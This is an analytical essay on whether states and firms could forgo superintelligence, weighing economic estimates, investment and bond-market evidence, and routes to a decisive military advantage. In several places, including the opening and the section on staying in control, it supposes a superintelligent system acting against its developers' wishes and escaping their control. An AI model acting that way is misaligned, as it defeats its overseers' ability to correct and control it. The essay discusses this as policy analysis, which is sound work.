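# Whether superintelligence is too valuable to give up

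## The argument that superintelligence is too valuable to give up

Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that would greatly exceed human performance in almost all cognitive work, from scientific research to military planning. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, used the word for an intellect much smarter than the best human brains, and its meaning has hardly changed since. Some of the largest AI companies intend to build such a system. Some people want the world not to build it because it might act against its developers' wishes in ways they could not stop, which is known as loss of control. The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, argues for preventing the development of superintelligence and building something else instead.

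People often argue that states and firms won't give up superintelligence because it is worth more, in money and military power, than anything they have ever renounced. On this view, past renunciations are no guide to what they will do.

Testing that reply requires defining three terms. Forgoing a technology means deciding not to build it at all, with no date for resuming. Pausing means stopping or slowing development for a time, intending to continue later. Restraint means any deliberate decision not to develop or use a technology that one could have, so it includes forgoing and pausing but not trying to build something and failing.

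The value of superintelligence is a stronger reason against giving it up than against pausing its development. A developer that pauses loses some years of returns and whatever ground a rival gains in the meantime, but can still build superintelligence afterwards, whereas a developer that gives it up loses all of that value. Someone who thinks superintelligence immensely valuable may even favour a long pause, to improve the odds of obtaining its benefits. A successful pause is therefore evidence that developers can stop, but much weaker evidence that they could stop permanently. Some proposals fall between the two, such as a prohibition that lasts until scientists agree that developers can proceed safely and the public consents. Such a prohibition is a pause if those conditions can be met, and otherwise amounts to giving up superintelligence.

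### The premises

People who make the reply seldom spell it out. In full it runs roughly as follows:

1. The expected payoff of superintelligence exceeds that of any technology that states or firms have ever restrained.
2. Much of that payoff goes to whoever is first, so abstaining is costly.
3. Past restraint succeeded only where those who practised it gave up little.
4. The perceived risk of catastrophe does not cancel the payoff.

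Therefore no precedent for restraint applies to superintelligence.

"Expected payoff" means the size of the gain multiplied by the chance of getting it, as the decision-maker sees both at the time. A government that gave up a weapon it believed would win wars made a large sacrifice, even if engineers later found that the weapon was useless.

Premises 1 and 3 together amount to the historical claim that no past case of restraint is like this one. Premise 2 explains why a state that would prefer a world without superintelligence might build it anyway. Premise 4 is meant to answer the obvious objection that superintelligence may also be more dangerous than anything people have restrained before. The conclusion is only about precedents, but people use it to argue that nobody will ever forgo superintelligence. That stronger claim also requires assuming that people cannot do what they have never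 done.

### Where the argument comes from

The most general earlier version of this argument is the technological completion conjecture. *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) conjectures that unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, people will sooner or later obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Bostrom's reasoning depends more on how easy a capability becomes to reach than on how valuable it is. Even if nobody pursues a capability, it comes closer as instruments and general understanding improve, until an indirect route opens or the direct route becomes so easy that a tiny effort succeeds. Bostrom named two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too difficult to reach however long people tried, or it might depend on a technology that people could develop but never do,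 even though research continues everywhere else. Forgoing superintelligence for good would be an example of the second.

The conjecture is about capabilities and doesn't specify which technology must provide them. A world without superintelligence could still cure the diseases and design the materials that people hope to get from it, by slower means, and the conjecture would hold for those capabilities. It also gives no dates, and Bostrom notes that obtaining a capability does not mean using it. That distinction is less reassuring for superintelligence than for a pathogen in a freezer, since a system able to outthink its developers may be dangerous as soon as it runs. The conjecture does give the argument a reason to doubt that a ban could be permanent. If the cost of building superintelligence keeps falling, a ban has to hold against ever cheaper attempts, and this would be true even if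 superintelligence were only moderately valuable.

Ten years later, Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* called giving up technological development in general "exceedingly unpromising". Inventive activity would have to nearly stop everywhere, and the resulting stagnation would itself be a catastrophe. But Bostrom thinks it can make sense to forgo particularly dangerous lines of research. His example is laser isotope separation, a method of enriching uranium that would make it easier to build a bomb in return for slightly cheaper nuclear energy. The example suits a defender of premise 3, because what Bostrom is willing to give up is worth so little. He adds that timing matters even if people are bound to develop everything, since it is better for protective technologies to arrive before destructive ones. This is an argument for pausing that is compatible with the completion conjecture.

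In *Planet in Peril*, the historian Michael Bess (2022) groups AI with fossil fuels, nuclear technology and synthetic biology as inventions so powerful that people find it hard not to pursue them. In all four cases, he says, people argue that if they hold back, someone else will get there first and they will be at that rival's mercy. He says efforts to rein in these technologies have failed amid such arguments. His account is close to premises 1 and 2.

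Bess nonetheless rejects the conclusion. He quotes the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who wrote under the heading "The Inevitability of a Transformed Future" that each new technology will contain the dangers of the last and bring worse ones. Bess calls this outlook a fallacy and offers the supersonic airliner as a counterexample. Engineers built Concorde, but it proved far too expensive for airlines to operate, and today's airliners fly no faster than those of the 1960s. I doubt this example would change the mind of anyone who holds premise 3.

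The airlines gave up an aircraft they could not run at a profit, which was a small sacrifice and hardly an act of restraint.

Recent versions of the argument are blunter. The essay *Driven to Extinction* is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human breadth, but its reasoning also applies to superintelligence. It argues that a company that binds itself to strict safety rules will lose to faster rivals, that no state will halt if halting risks its global position, and that rival states would carry on even under a universal ban. In American policy, the same reasoning is used to argue for moving faster. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a new Manhattan Project its top recommendation in 2024, according to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security*, which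 opposes the idea. The paper *Superintelligence Strategy* ties American competitiveness in AI to both economic and military survival, according to Zvi's summary in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects a "decisive and overwhelming military advantage", a phrase quoted with some disapproval in Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*.

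### Four senses of value

"Value" covers at least four different things in this debate, and the argument tends to slide between them.

- Total value is the whole benefit of a technology, whoever receives it. If a superintelligent system found a cure for Alzheimer's disease, every healthy year that patients gained would count.
- Appropriable value is the part of the benefit that the developer can keep, such as what the company could charge for that cure before competitors sold a copy.
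- Positional value comes from having something before or instead of a rival, and so is a loss to the rival. The American monopoly on the atomic bomb had it until the Soviet test of 1949.
- Marginal value is what a technology adds beyond the best alternative still allowed. Concorde's was a few hours saved on a crossing that ordinary jets also made.

Premise 1 is most plausible as a claim about total value, but no single decision-maker receives all of it. A company's directors consider the value the company can keep. A government looks more broadly, at its citizens' share and its standing against rivals, but it too has little reason to count benefits that go to everyone else.

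A state that gives up superintelligence alone loses position relative to its rivals. If two rivals both give it up, neither loses position to the other, so positional value is not part of what they give up under a joint ban. Premise 2 therefore means that a state loses more by abstaining alone. It also makes an agreement harder to trust, because each side could gain position by cheating, but a state that believes the other side will comply loses no more by joining. Adding military advantage to the economic benefits overstates what humanity would lose, because that advantage is a transfer between states rather than a gain for humanity as a whole.

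The comparison with the past depends most on marginal value. A state that gives up one weapon but keeps the rest of its arsenal loses only the difference that weapon would have made. If premise 3 is based on this measure, and past sacrifices were small by it, then premise 1 must be based on it too, with superintelligence compared to whatever AI a ban would still permit. The better the substitutes that Aguirre and others want to build, the less there is to give up. But if superintelligence could do things that no collection of narrower systems ever could, its marginal value would stay close to its total value, and premise 1 would still hold.

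### Harder than any precedent, or impossible

If all four premises are true, forgoing superintelligence would be harder than any restraint people have managed so far. They could still manage it, since people have done unprecedented things before. Bess points to Western Europe, which in 1950 was recovering from the latest in centuries of wars and four decades later was signing the Maastricht Treaty. But political change on this scale is slow. Bess allows about a century and a half for the global institutions he wants, and he wrote when he could place general-purpose machines three to five decades away. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, describes employees of the AI company Anthropic warning of mass death from AI within the next few years.

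Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, gives a more direct reason to distinguish "harder" from "impossible". He sees serious barriers to restraint between states but still calls thoroughgoing success "a live possibility". He argues that political will might change dramatically once AI starts to transform the world, and that governments have made efforts on the necessary scale before when they had enough will. Frontier AI also needs large amounts of computing hardware from a very specific supply chain, which an enforcer could control. And if the risks are unprecedented, unprecedented efforts at coordination could be worth making, but the argument from value tends to assume that effort stays the same however large the prize is.

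However, Carlsmith mostly defends something closer to a pause, with time for safety research and the ability to stop if the evidence gets worse. Control over hardware suits a pause better than a permanent ban because, on Bostrom's reasoning, a violator would need less hardware and skill with each decade. A claim that a ban is impossible has to rest on a mechanism like this one that eventually defeats any ban, not on how valuable superintelligence would be.

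### What would count against each premise

Premise 1 would be false if superintelligence could not be built. Newport maintains that Anthropic and OpenAI are not able to create it. If he is right, their efforts have a smaller expected benefit, and less would be lost by abandoning them. But his claim covers only two companies, and giving up superintelligence permanently means giving up what anyone might ever build. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* traces the forecast of superintelligence to the people building these systems and finds little scientific consensus behind it. That is a reason to discount their estimates of the benefit, but they can still act on those estimates. Historical evidence would also count if people had restrained a technology that looked about as valuable to them as superintelligence looks to its developers now.

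The main question for premise 2 is how quickly latecomers catch up. The American atomic monopoly lasted four years, and Bostrom notes that without its spies the Soviet Union would have needed only another year or two. AI Frontiers stresses that the subsequent arms race brought the United States closer to destruction than ever before. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. A defender can answer that superintelligence might let its owner stop rivals from following, so even a short lead would be enough. That answer would be weaker if AI developers quickly copied one another, and stronger if the leader kept extending its lead.

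Premise 3 is a universal claim, so one clear exception refutes it, and critics have compiled lists of technologies that people have restrained in order to find one. For an exception to be clear, the technology must have been within reach, the people who gave it up must have done so deliberately and believed they were losing a large benefit, and the restraint must have lasted.

Premise 4 depends on what decision-makers believe and on who else might go ahead. Bess imagines a deal that pays you a million dollars if you win and kills you and your family if you lose. You might accept if the chance of losing were one in a trillion, but he expects that most people would refuse at one in 20. Bostrom shows how a rival changes the decision. If the leaders of the Manhattan Project had faced a 1 per cent chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and had needed ten more years of study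 to settle the matter, they would have wanted humanity to wait. But they would also have feared that Hitler would not wait, and they might have run the risk to prevent a Nazi monopoly. Evidence against premise 4 would therefore be a case in which leaders took a grave danger seriously and gave up a large gain even though a rival might not.

In another of Bostrom's thought experiments, almost everyone can take an action that would save them a fraction of a year's income but would devastate civilization if half the world took it. He thinks a saving of less than 1 per cent might be enough to tempt that many people. If he is right, people can fail to hold back even for a very small gain when most of the harm falls on others and nobody enforces a rule. That is discouraging for anyone who hopes to forgo superintelligence, but it also suggests that its exceptional value may not be the main obstacle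 to giving it up.

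## What superintelligence is expected to be worth economically

The argument's first premise is that superintelligence has a larger expected payoff than anything people have restrained before. Economists' estimates of the effect of advanced AI range from adding less than 1 per cent to productivity over a decade to making the economy grow by 30 per cent every year. Most of these estimates are for AI that can do what people do, not for AI that far exceeds them. But a superintelligent system that obeyed its owners could do at least as much, so an estimate for human-level AI, if correct, is a minimum for superintelligence.

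### Estimates of the total gain

The largest estimate comes from *If We Succeed* (2022), by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. He imagines general-purpose AI, which could quickly learn any task that people can do, raising everyone on Earth to an income that would be respectable in a rich country. He sets this at the 88th percentile in the United States, a choice he admits is somewhat arbitrary. World output would have to rise from $76 trillion to $750 trillion a year. Russell discounts the gain at 5 per cent, which means treating $105 next year as worth $100 today, so a permanent gain of $674 trillion a year is worth 674 ÷ 0.05 trillion, or about $13.5 quadrillion. His estimate falls to $9.4 quadrillion if the technology takes ten years to phase in, and to $6.8 quadrillion if it takes twenty.

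Russell expects general-purpose AI to raise world output per head tenfold, even without new inventions, by using what people already have more effectively. Software and robots that know every trade could, for example, build a bridge without layers of specialists and contractors. The last tenfold rise, between 1820 and 2010, took railways, electricity, cars and computers. In *AI Regulation*, his opening statement to a US Senate hearing where he argued for regulation, Russell (2023) put the value of general-purpose AI at no less than $14 quadrillion and compared that value to a huge magnet pulling the field forward. In *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, Russell (2023) told the senators that the prospect was already drawing massive investment and would draw more as the goal came closer.

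His total is the monetary value of a target, not a forecast. He concedes that land, human attention and perhaps raw materials would become more expensive, and that companies or countries might hoard the technology. He also assumes that the world economy would never grow without AI, though correcting this lowers the total less than one might expect. If output grew by 3 per cent a year anyway, it would reach $750 trillion in a little under eighty years. On a rough calculation, having that output now rather than then would still be worth about $12 quadrillion, because at a 5 per cent discount rate, output more than eighty years away adds very little to the total.

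Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, describe how an economy might grow that fast. They consider transformative AI, meaning machines that perform every economically valuable task better than people and without their help, which is close to superintelligence. In an ordinary economy machines need workers. Economists often write this as

Y = [aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where Y is output, K is the stock of machines (computers included), L is human labour, a is the weight on machines, and ρ is a number no greater than 1 that is higher the more easily machines replace people. Suppose a is one half and the economy starts with equal amounts of K and L. If ρ is −1, no number of extra machines can more than double output, because people are the bottleneck. If ρ is one half, output keeps rising as machines accumulate, and once machines are plentiful it grows about as fast as they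 do.

Full automation would remove the human bottleneck, because factories can make more computers but nobody can copy a brain. Growiec and Prettner put the historical growth of computing power at 20 to 30 per cent a year, and they think output growth could rise towards that rate. At 30 per cent a year, an economy doubles in less than three years and grows tenfold in less than nine. If AI also does the research, it creates a feedback loop by finding better technology, including better AI.

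The weak point is Growiec and Prettner's assumption that sufficient investment overcomes other constraints on the machines, such as energy, cooling and the limits of chip miniaturization. If it didn't, energy would replace labour in the formula and the ceiling would return. They also don't conclude that humanity should go ahead with the technology, since a planner acting for everyone might prefer to forgo it if some risk of extinction remained.

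At the other end of the range, the economist Daron Acemoglu concluded in 2024 that AI would raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, by about 0.7 percentage points over ten years, according to *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026). Estimates of this type multiply the share of the economy made up of tasks AI can do by the cost savings on those tasks. For example, if AI cut costs by 15 per cent on tasks that make up 5 per cent of the economy, productivity would rise by about 0.75 per cent. The result is small because the AI does few tasks and does them only somewhat more cheaply.

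Growiec and Prettner object that this reasoning fails once AI does research or outperforms people at tasks of every complexity. I think they are right that Acemoglu's figure describes a different technology from superintelligence. Someone could accept the figure for the AI of 2024 and still think superintelligence would be worth quadrillions. To use it against premise 1, a sceptic also has to argue that AI will stay roughly as it was in 2024.

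Events since 2024 have not settled the matter. Wachter and Wachter report that AI investment accounted for about a fifth of the 2.2 per cent growth in American output in the year to the last quarter of 2025. But that investment is mostly spending on building AI, whereas Acemoglu estimated what businesses would gain from using it. According to an article published by the IMF (2026), GDP figures overstate AI's immediate contribution because they count capital spending, and understate its wider effect because they miss productivity gains elsewhere. Statistics missed the early gains from information technology in the same way. Acemoglu's estimate also covers ten years, most of which are still to come.

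### What firms reveal by spending

Company budgets are a different kind of evidence, because a firm that is wrong about AI loses its own money. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle account for most spending on AI infrastructure. Wachter and Wachter added up the five companies' capital expenditure, or spending on long-lived assets such as data centres.

| Year | Five firms' capital spending | Relative to US GDP | Basis |
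|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $155 billion | 0.6% | Annual reports |
| 2024 | $226 billion | 0.8% | Annual reports |
| 2025 | $381 billion | 1.2% | Earnings disclosures, and annual reports where available |
| 2026 | $755 billion | 2.4% | Company forecasts, with an analysts' compilation for Microsoft (unaudited) |
| 2027 | $1,090 billion | 3.4% | Wachter and Wachter's own estimate (unaudited) |

Some of this money goes on warehouses and ordinary cloud computing, and the firms spend it worldwide, so measuring it against American GDP is imprecise. Still, for comparison, the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s peaked at about 1.5 per cent of GDP. That boom also shows that many firms can misjudge an investment at the same time.

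Revenue is well behind investment. Wachter and Wachter estimate that Oracle will invest $105 billion in its 2027 financial year, more than the $90 billion of revenue it has told investors to expect. Neither figure is audited. AI developers often quote an annual run rate, usually a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve. Run rates are also unaudited and leave out costs, so they are poor evidence of what a business will eventually earn.

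Wachter and Wachter try to infer how productive firms must expect AI to be from how much they invest. In their model, a firm invests until the expected return on one more data centre just covers its cost, so its desired capital rises in proportion to the productivity it expects from that capital. To justify the investment projected through 2027, productivity in the AI sector has to jump by a factor of about 2.7. With no further jumps, this adds 5 percentage points to GDP by 2030. They then allow for another jump of the same size in each of two years, each with a 50 per cent probability. If both happen, they add 58 points according to the paper's abstract and about 40 according to its introduction.

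The spending supports only the 5 points. Wachter and Wachter chose the 50 per cent probability to represent maximal uncertainty and did not infer it from the firms' behaviour. They do infer one later probability from share prices, about 4 per cent a year for a further jump after 2030, but they call it a back-of-the-envelope figure. Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* points out that the analysis assumes AI firms have accurate expectations. A firm might also spend heavily because it fears losing its existing business to a rival, in which case its budget overstates what it expects AI to add to the economy.

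However, modest beliefs about AI are enough to justify the firms' present spending, at least for a year or two. This report's own arithmetic, using assumed inputs, shows why. Suppose AI will produce a surplus of $20 trillion a year, and a company thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of keeping 5 per cent of that. Success would bring in $1 trillion a year. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, that income for ever is worth $10 trillion today, so a 10 per cent chance of it is worth $1 trillion, which is more than all five firms plan to invest in 2026. If the income started ten years later, the chance would be worth about $390 billion, still nearly twice Amazon's forecast of $200 billion, the largest of the five.

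The assumed surplus is a small part of what Russell envisages. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) cites a 2023 estimate that AI's global rewards would be $17.1 to $25.6 trillion a year, and the assumed surplus falls within that range. So a technology worth quadrillions of dollars to the world might be worth a trillion or so to the company deciding whether to build it. A regulator would have to overcome that smaller incentive, which is still enormous, rather than one worth quadrillions.

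A government would count much more of the surplus than a firm can keep. If the United States received a quarter of that surplus, roughly its present share of world output, the same calculation gives $5 trillion. Abraham and colleagues distinguish what a country gains by developing AGI first from what its rival gains by adopting it later, and assume both gains are positive. So a state that abstains alone could still share in the economic benefits, as long as the developer lets the technology spread. If every state abstains, nobody gets them. Positional value is the opposite, because a state loses it only by abstaining alone.

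### What bond prices imply

Bond prices are a check on whether investors outside the AI industry expect explosive growth. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish proposed the test in 2023. It relies on real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer in future have less reason to save now, so borrowers have to offer them more. People who expect AI to kill them have little reason to save either. Both beliefs should push long-term real rates up, and a simple version of the relationship is

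r = d + γg + h

where r is the real interest rate, d is people's impatience, g is the growth they expect in their consumption, h is the annual chance of extinction, and γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. If γ is 2, each extra percentage point of expected growth adds two points to the interest rate. Uncertainty works in the other direction, because cautious people save more.

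In 2023, real interest rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low. Chow and colleagues concluded from this that either transformative AI was unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come.

Rates have since risen. The US Treasury's 30-year inflation-protected bond yielded 3.05 per cent in mid-July 2026, the highest since the Treasury reintroduced it in 2010, according to Advisor Perspectives' *3% Real TIPS Yields* (2026). The ten-year version yielded 2.50 per cent at an auction on 30 July. The timing of the rise does not fit the idea that investors now expect explosive growth.

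Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, studied the natural rate of interest, the real rate that should prevail once temporary shocks have passed. Many estimates of it have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. If AI were the cause, the rate should have risen when news about AI arrived. But over the three-day windows around such news, each of their four estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points. News about government budgets accounted for about a fifth of the rise since 2020, and they call the rest a puzzle. Econbrowser's *Whither Real Rates?* attributes high rates to expansionary fiscal policy, slowing growth and the erosion of policy credibility. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin discussed why Silicon Valley's growth expectations were not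 yet showing up in interest rates.

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) also found that long-term bond yields fell around 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner. In the simplest model, the average release led investors either to lower their expectations of consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or to lower the annual chance they gave to an extreme outcome, such as extinction or the end of scarcity, by about 0.1 percentage points. On that reading, investors respond to AI progress but do not expect it to cause explosive growth.

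AI could also speed up growth without raising interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a model by the economist Caleb Maresca in which growth rises from 2 to 11 per cent while the risk-free interest rate falls to nearly zero. As Andrews and Farboodi explain the mechanism, good news about AI can shift wealth towards people who own risky assets, and leave the people whose saving sets the price of safe bonds expecting to consume less. The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* suggests that faster growth could make American government debt safer and so cheaper to finance. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that growth can take different forms. If AI mainly gave people longer healthy lives, for instance, they might save more to pay for them. Central bankers disagree too. Christensen and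 Rudebusch quote Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, who expects AI to raise the natural rate, while the Fed's chair, Kevin Warsh, thinks it allows for lower rates.

A more important limitation here is that the test could miss a modest chance of transformative AI. Suppose investors see a 10 per cent chance that, before a 30-year bond matures, AI either kills everyone or makes them so rich that the repayment is worthless to them. The bond should be 10 per cent cheaper. Spread over 30 years, that adds only about 0.35 percentage points to its annual yield, which an ordinary change in fiscal policy could hide. A 50 per cent chance would add 2.3 points, leaving less than one point of the July yield for everything else. So bond prices are hard to reconcile with confidence that AI will soon transform the world, but they are compatible with the 10 per cent chance that would justify a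 company's spending. Similarly, in Wachter and Wachter's model, long-term growth of about 7 per cent a year raises the risk-free rate by only half a point.

### How much narrower AI could deliver

None of these figures measures how much more superintelligence would be worth than the AI that people could still build under a ban. Aguirre maintains that people can create the beneficial technologies they want from AGI without building AGI itself. He regards AGI as the combination of high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence, and he would permit powerful "Tool AI" that does not combine all three. A tool could be superhuman at one job, or good at many jobs under close human supervision. He expects such tools to revolutionize medicine, speed up science and improve education.

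In his account, companies instead pursue AGI because they hope to capture a significant fraction of the world's $100 trillion of annual output by replacing human workers. Some of that money would be wages that workers now receive, and transferring it to shareholders would not make the world richer. Under a ban, companies might therefore lose a larger share of what they hope for than patients waiting for a cure would.

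Russell disagrees about how far tools can go. He says general-purpose AI would bring far greater benefits than any collection of narrow systems, because a single general system can plan a project, carry it out and deal with whatever comes up. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* says the leading companies are trying to build a "digital worker" able to complete open-ended tasks. In Growiec and Prettner's account, explosive growth depends on removing people from the process. A tool that waits for human approval still depends on people, the slowest part of the economy, so its users get better equipment but not explosive growth.

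I find this reply convincing about growth rates but less so about what people would eventually have. If tools doubled ordinary growth from 3 to 6 per cent a year, output would rise tenfold in about forty years, compared with less than nine at 30 per cent. The cost of this delay depends heavily on the discount rate. Russell's figure halves when the gain takes twenty years to phase in, so on his assumptions a delay of that length costs nearly $7 quadrillion. At a discount rate of 1 per cent, it would cost only about a tenth of the total. A government that cared about later generations nearly as much as about its present citizens could regard tools as a good substitute, provided that the gains from tools did not hit a permanent ceiling.

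The economic loss from a ban also depends on what it prohibits. A ban on superintelligence alone would leave most of Russell's $13.5 quadrillion available, because his calculation requires AI with human breadth that applies existing technology, but not AI much cleverer than people. The 2023 estimate that Abraham and colleagues cite is for AI in general, so much of the company's $1 trillion might also survive such a ban. Heavy spending on data centres is correspondingly weak evidence of what superintelligence in particular is worth.

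Aguirre, however, wants to prohibit AGI too. He expects that once AI systems are as good as human researchers at AI research, they will probably cause a runaway increase in capability. If he is right, a ban that permitted human-level AI would be very hard to maintain, and people who wanted to forgo superintelligence would have to give up the digital worker as well. The cost of the ban would then include most of the gain Russell describes, even though these people feared superintelligence and not the digital worker.

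## What a decisive military advantage would require, and what states expect

A government deciding whether to forgo superintelligence also has to consider what a rival might do with it. The strongest claim about its military value is that it would give a state a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on every rival, including those with nuclear weapons. If so, abstaining alone would do a state great harm, as the argument's second premise says, because a state that came second might never recover. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses a similar definition from Bostrom, under which the leader could achieve complete world domination.

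A decisive military advantage is a much higher standard than military superiority, and a state could win every conventional battle without having one. The United States is 15 times wealthier than Russia, as *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* points out, but Russia's nuclear weapons limit how far Washington can coerce it.

### Routes to a decisive advantage

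Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, ask what the Allies could have done in the Second World War with tens of millions of Robert Oppenheimers. AI systems that could do the work of great scientists might design new weapons, and strategies for using them, far faster than a rival's human researchers. This is the most direct route to a decisive military advantage. A second is industrial growth. If AI took over most design and production work, its owner could build forces that no rival could match. A third is cyber operations, which might disable an enemy's communications or weapons.

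The remaining route is to defeat a rival's second strike, its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after an attack. An attacker could try to find and destroy the rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers before they fired, or to intercept the warheads after launch. The other routes give a decisive advantage over a nuclear power only if they make this one possible.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that superintelligence would give its first developer a decisive advantage only if it produced a very sudden leap in military capability and undermined nuclear deterrence. The leap would have to be sudden because rivals could keep pace with gradual improvement. The claim of a decisive advantage also implicitly depends on rivals being unable to copy or sabotage the leading system in time, and on the leader turning its AI into working forces.

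The four conditions are not independent. A system that improved itself enormously within weeks would be harder to catch and better at designing weapons, so the chance of a decisive advantage depends heavily on how fast AI could improve. That chance could differ from the figure of about 6 per cent that would apply if the conditions were independent and each had an even chance of holding.

### Getting far enough ahead

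Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any single step in AI capability would give a state a decisive military advantage. They imagine numbered levels of capability, where a state at level 30 might overpower a rival at level 15 but perhaps not one at level 29. A state therefore needs a large lead, and being first to some threshold may not provide one.

The faster technology advances, the larger the gap a given head start produces. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote a forecast by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a decade. At that pace, a six-month lead would equal five years of ordinary progress. In an intelligence explosion, where each AI system quickly builds a better one, it could equal much more.

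The gaps may be smaller for two reasons. Adding computing power and data yields diminishing returns, so advancing the frontier may be harder than catching up with it. A follower can also train its own model on the answers of the leader's model, a technique called distillation. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that better algorithms might escape these diminishing returns, in which case the leader could keep extending its lead.

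A rival could also steal the model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote in 2025 that people generally placed AI companies at level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, and that only level 5 would keep out a determined and well-funded state. They doubted that a company could close the gap within a few months. Theft would help a rival less if progress were very fast, because the stolen model would soon be out of date and the rival would still need the skill to improve it. AI might also help companies secure their systems. Theft is therefore a stronger objection to a decisive advantage that takes years to build than to one that arrives in weeks.

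Sabotage is the rival's other option. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, in which states threaten to disable any project that comes close to superintelligence, by cyberattack or, as a last resort, by bombing its data centres. This can prevent a decisive advantage only if the rival knows when to act, and Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* doubts that it would know. American aircraft could detect a Soviet nuclear test by collecting radioactive particles from the air, but the launch of Sputnik in 1957 and the recent advances of the Chinese company DeepSeek were both surprises. Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that sabotage works only if it comes early, because a leader far enough ahead will already have trained the AI it needs.

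The rival may therefore have to attack while the danger still looks speculative. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction as long as it remains theoretical. That makes a war to prevent it less likely, but also makes it more likely that a leading state could get far ahead without interference.

Finally, someone has to remain in control of the system. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that an intelligence explosion, the event most likely to produce a large enough lead, also makes loss of control more likely. If the AI escaped its developers' control, no state would have a decisive advantage. This risk lowers the expected military benefit even for a government that cares only about power.

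### From better AI to deployed forces

A state must build new weapons and train people to use them before they can help it win a war. Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe studied how earlier general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, changed armed forces. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, the two consider it rather unlikely that a state could quickly turn advances in AI into military dominance. On this view, military strength depends mainly on having many of the most important weapons, and slow progress in robotics would limit how fast a state could manufacture them.

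The political scientist James Fearon adds an organizational obstacle in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Even if AI had a brilliant design for a swarm of drones, people would still have to make thousands of small decisions about factories, production and training, and they would often disagree because their interests differ. Fearon suspects that the state that uses AI to reform its defence industry will gain most, and whether a state can do this may depend more on its government and society than on its AI.

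Pimpale replies that much of the cost of military hardware is intellectual work, which AI could automate without any progress in robotics. He expects AI to be able to cut the cost of developing and making such hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s. As evidence, he cites the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development made up 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, and administration and sales another 21 to 22 per cent. The remaining 31 to 51 per cent was production costs, which include technicians' wages and materials as well as engineers' time.

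These figures support a smaller saving than Pimpale predicts. If AI did all the research and administration for nothing, production costs would remain, so total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To reach a factor of ten, production costs would also have to fall by between two thirds and four fifths. Pimpale argues that they could fall a long way, because components are expensive mainly for the design and testing that go into them. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. He may be right about such components, but rockets and warships also need large amounts of metal, fuel and factory space, which AI would not make cheap by taking over research and administration.

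A state with a smaller saving could still gain a great deal without a decisive advantage. Goldstein and Salib note that nuclear weapons did not deter Russia from invading Ukraine, because the invasion did not threaten the existence of the United States. In wars like this, the side with the stronger conventional forces can usually expect to win. An AI superpower could win more of them, and a United States that fell behind might be unable to stop Chinese expansion in the South China Sea, though it could still defend its own territory. A government might give up a lot for that kind of superiority, but states have pursued similar military advantages before, and have sometimes limited them by treaty.

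Fearon doubts that the gain would always favour the aggressor. Better targeting helps defenders too, and an attacker has to cross open ground. Cyberattacks would also make generals less confident that a complicated operation would go to plan, which could discourage them from starting one. But he thinks a state that could find every intrusion in its own systems while disabling its enemy's systems might have a great advantage in conventional war, at least for a while.

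### Whether AI could defeat a second strike

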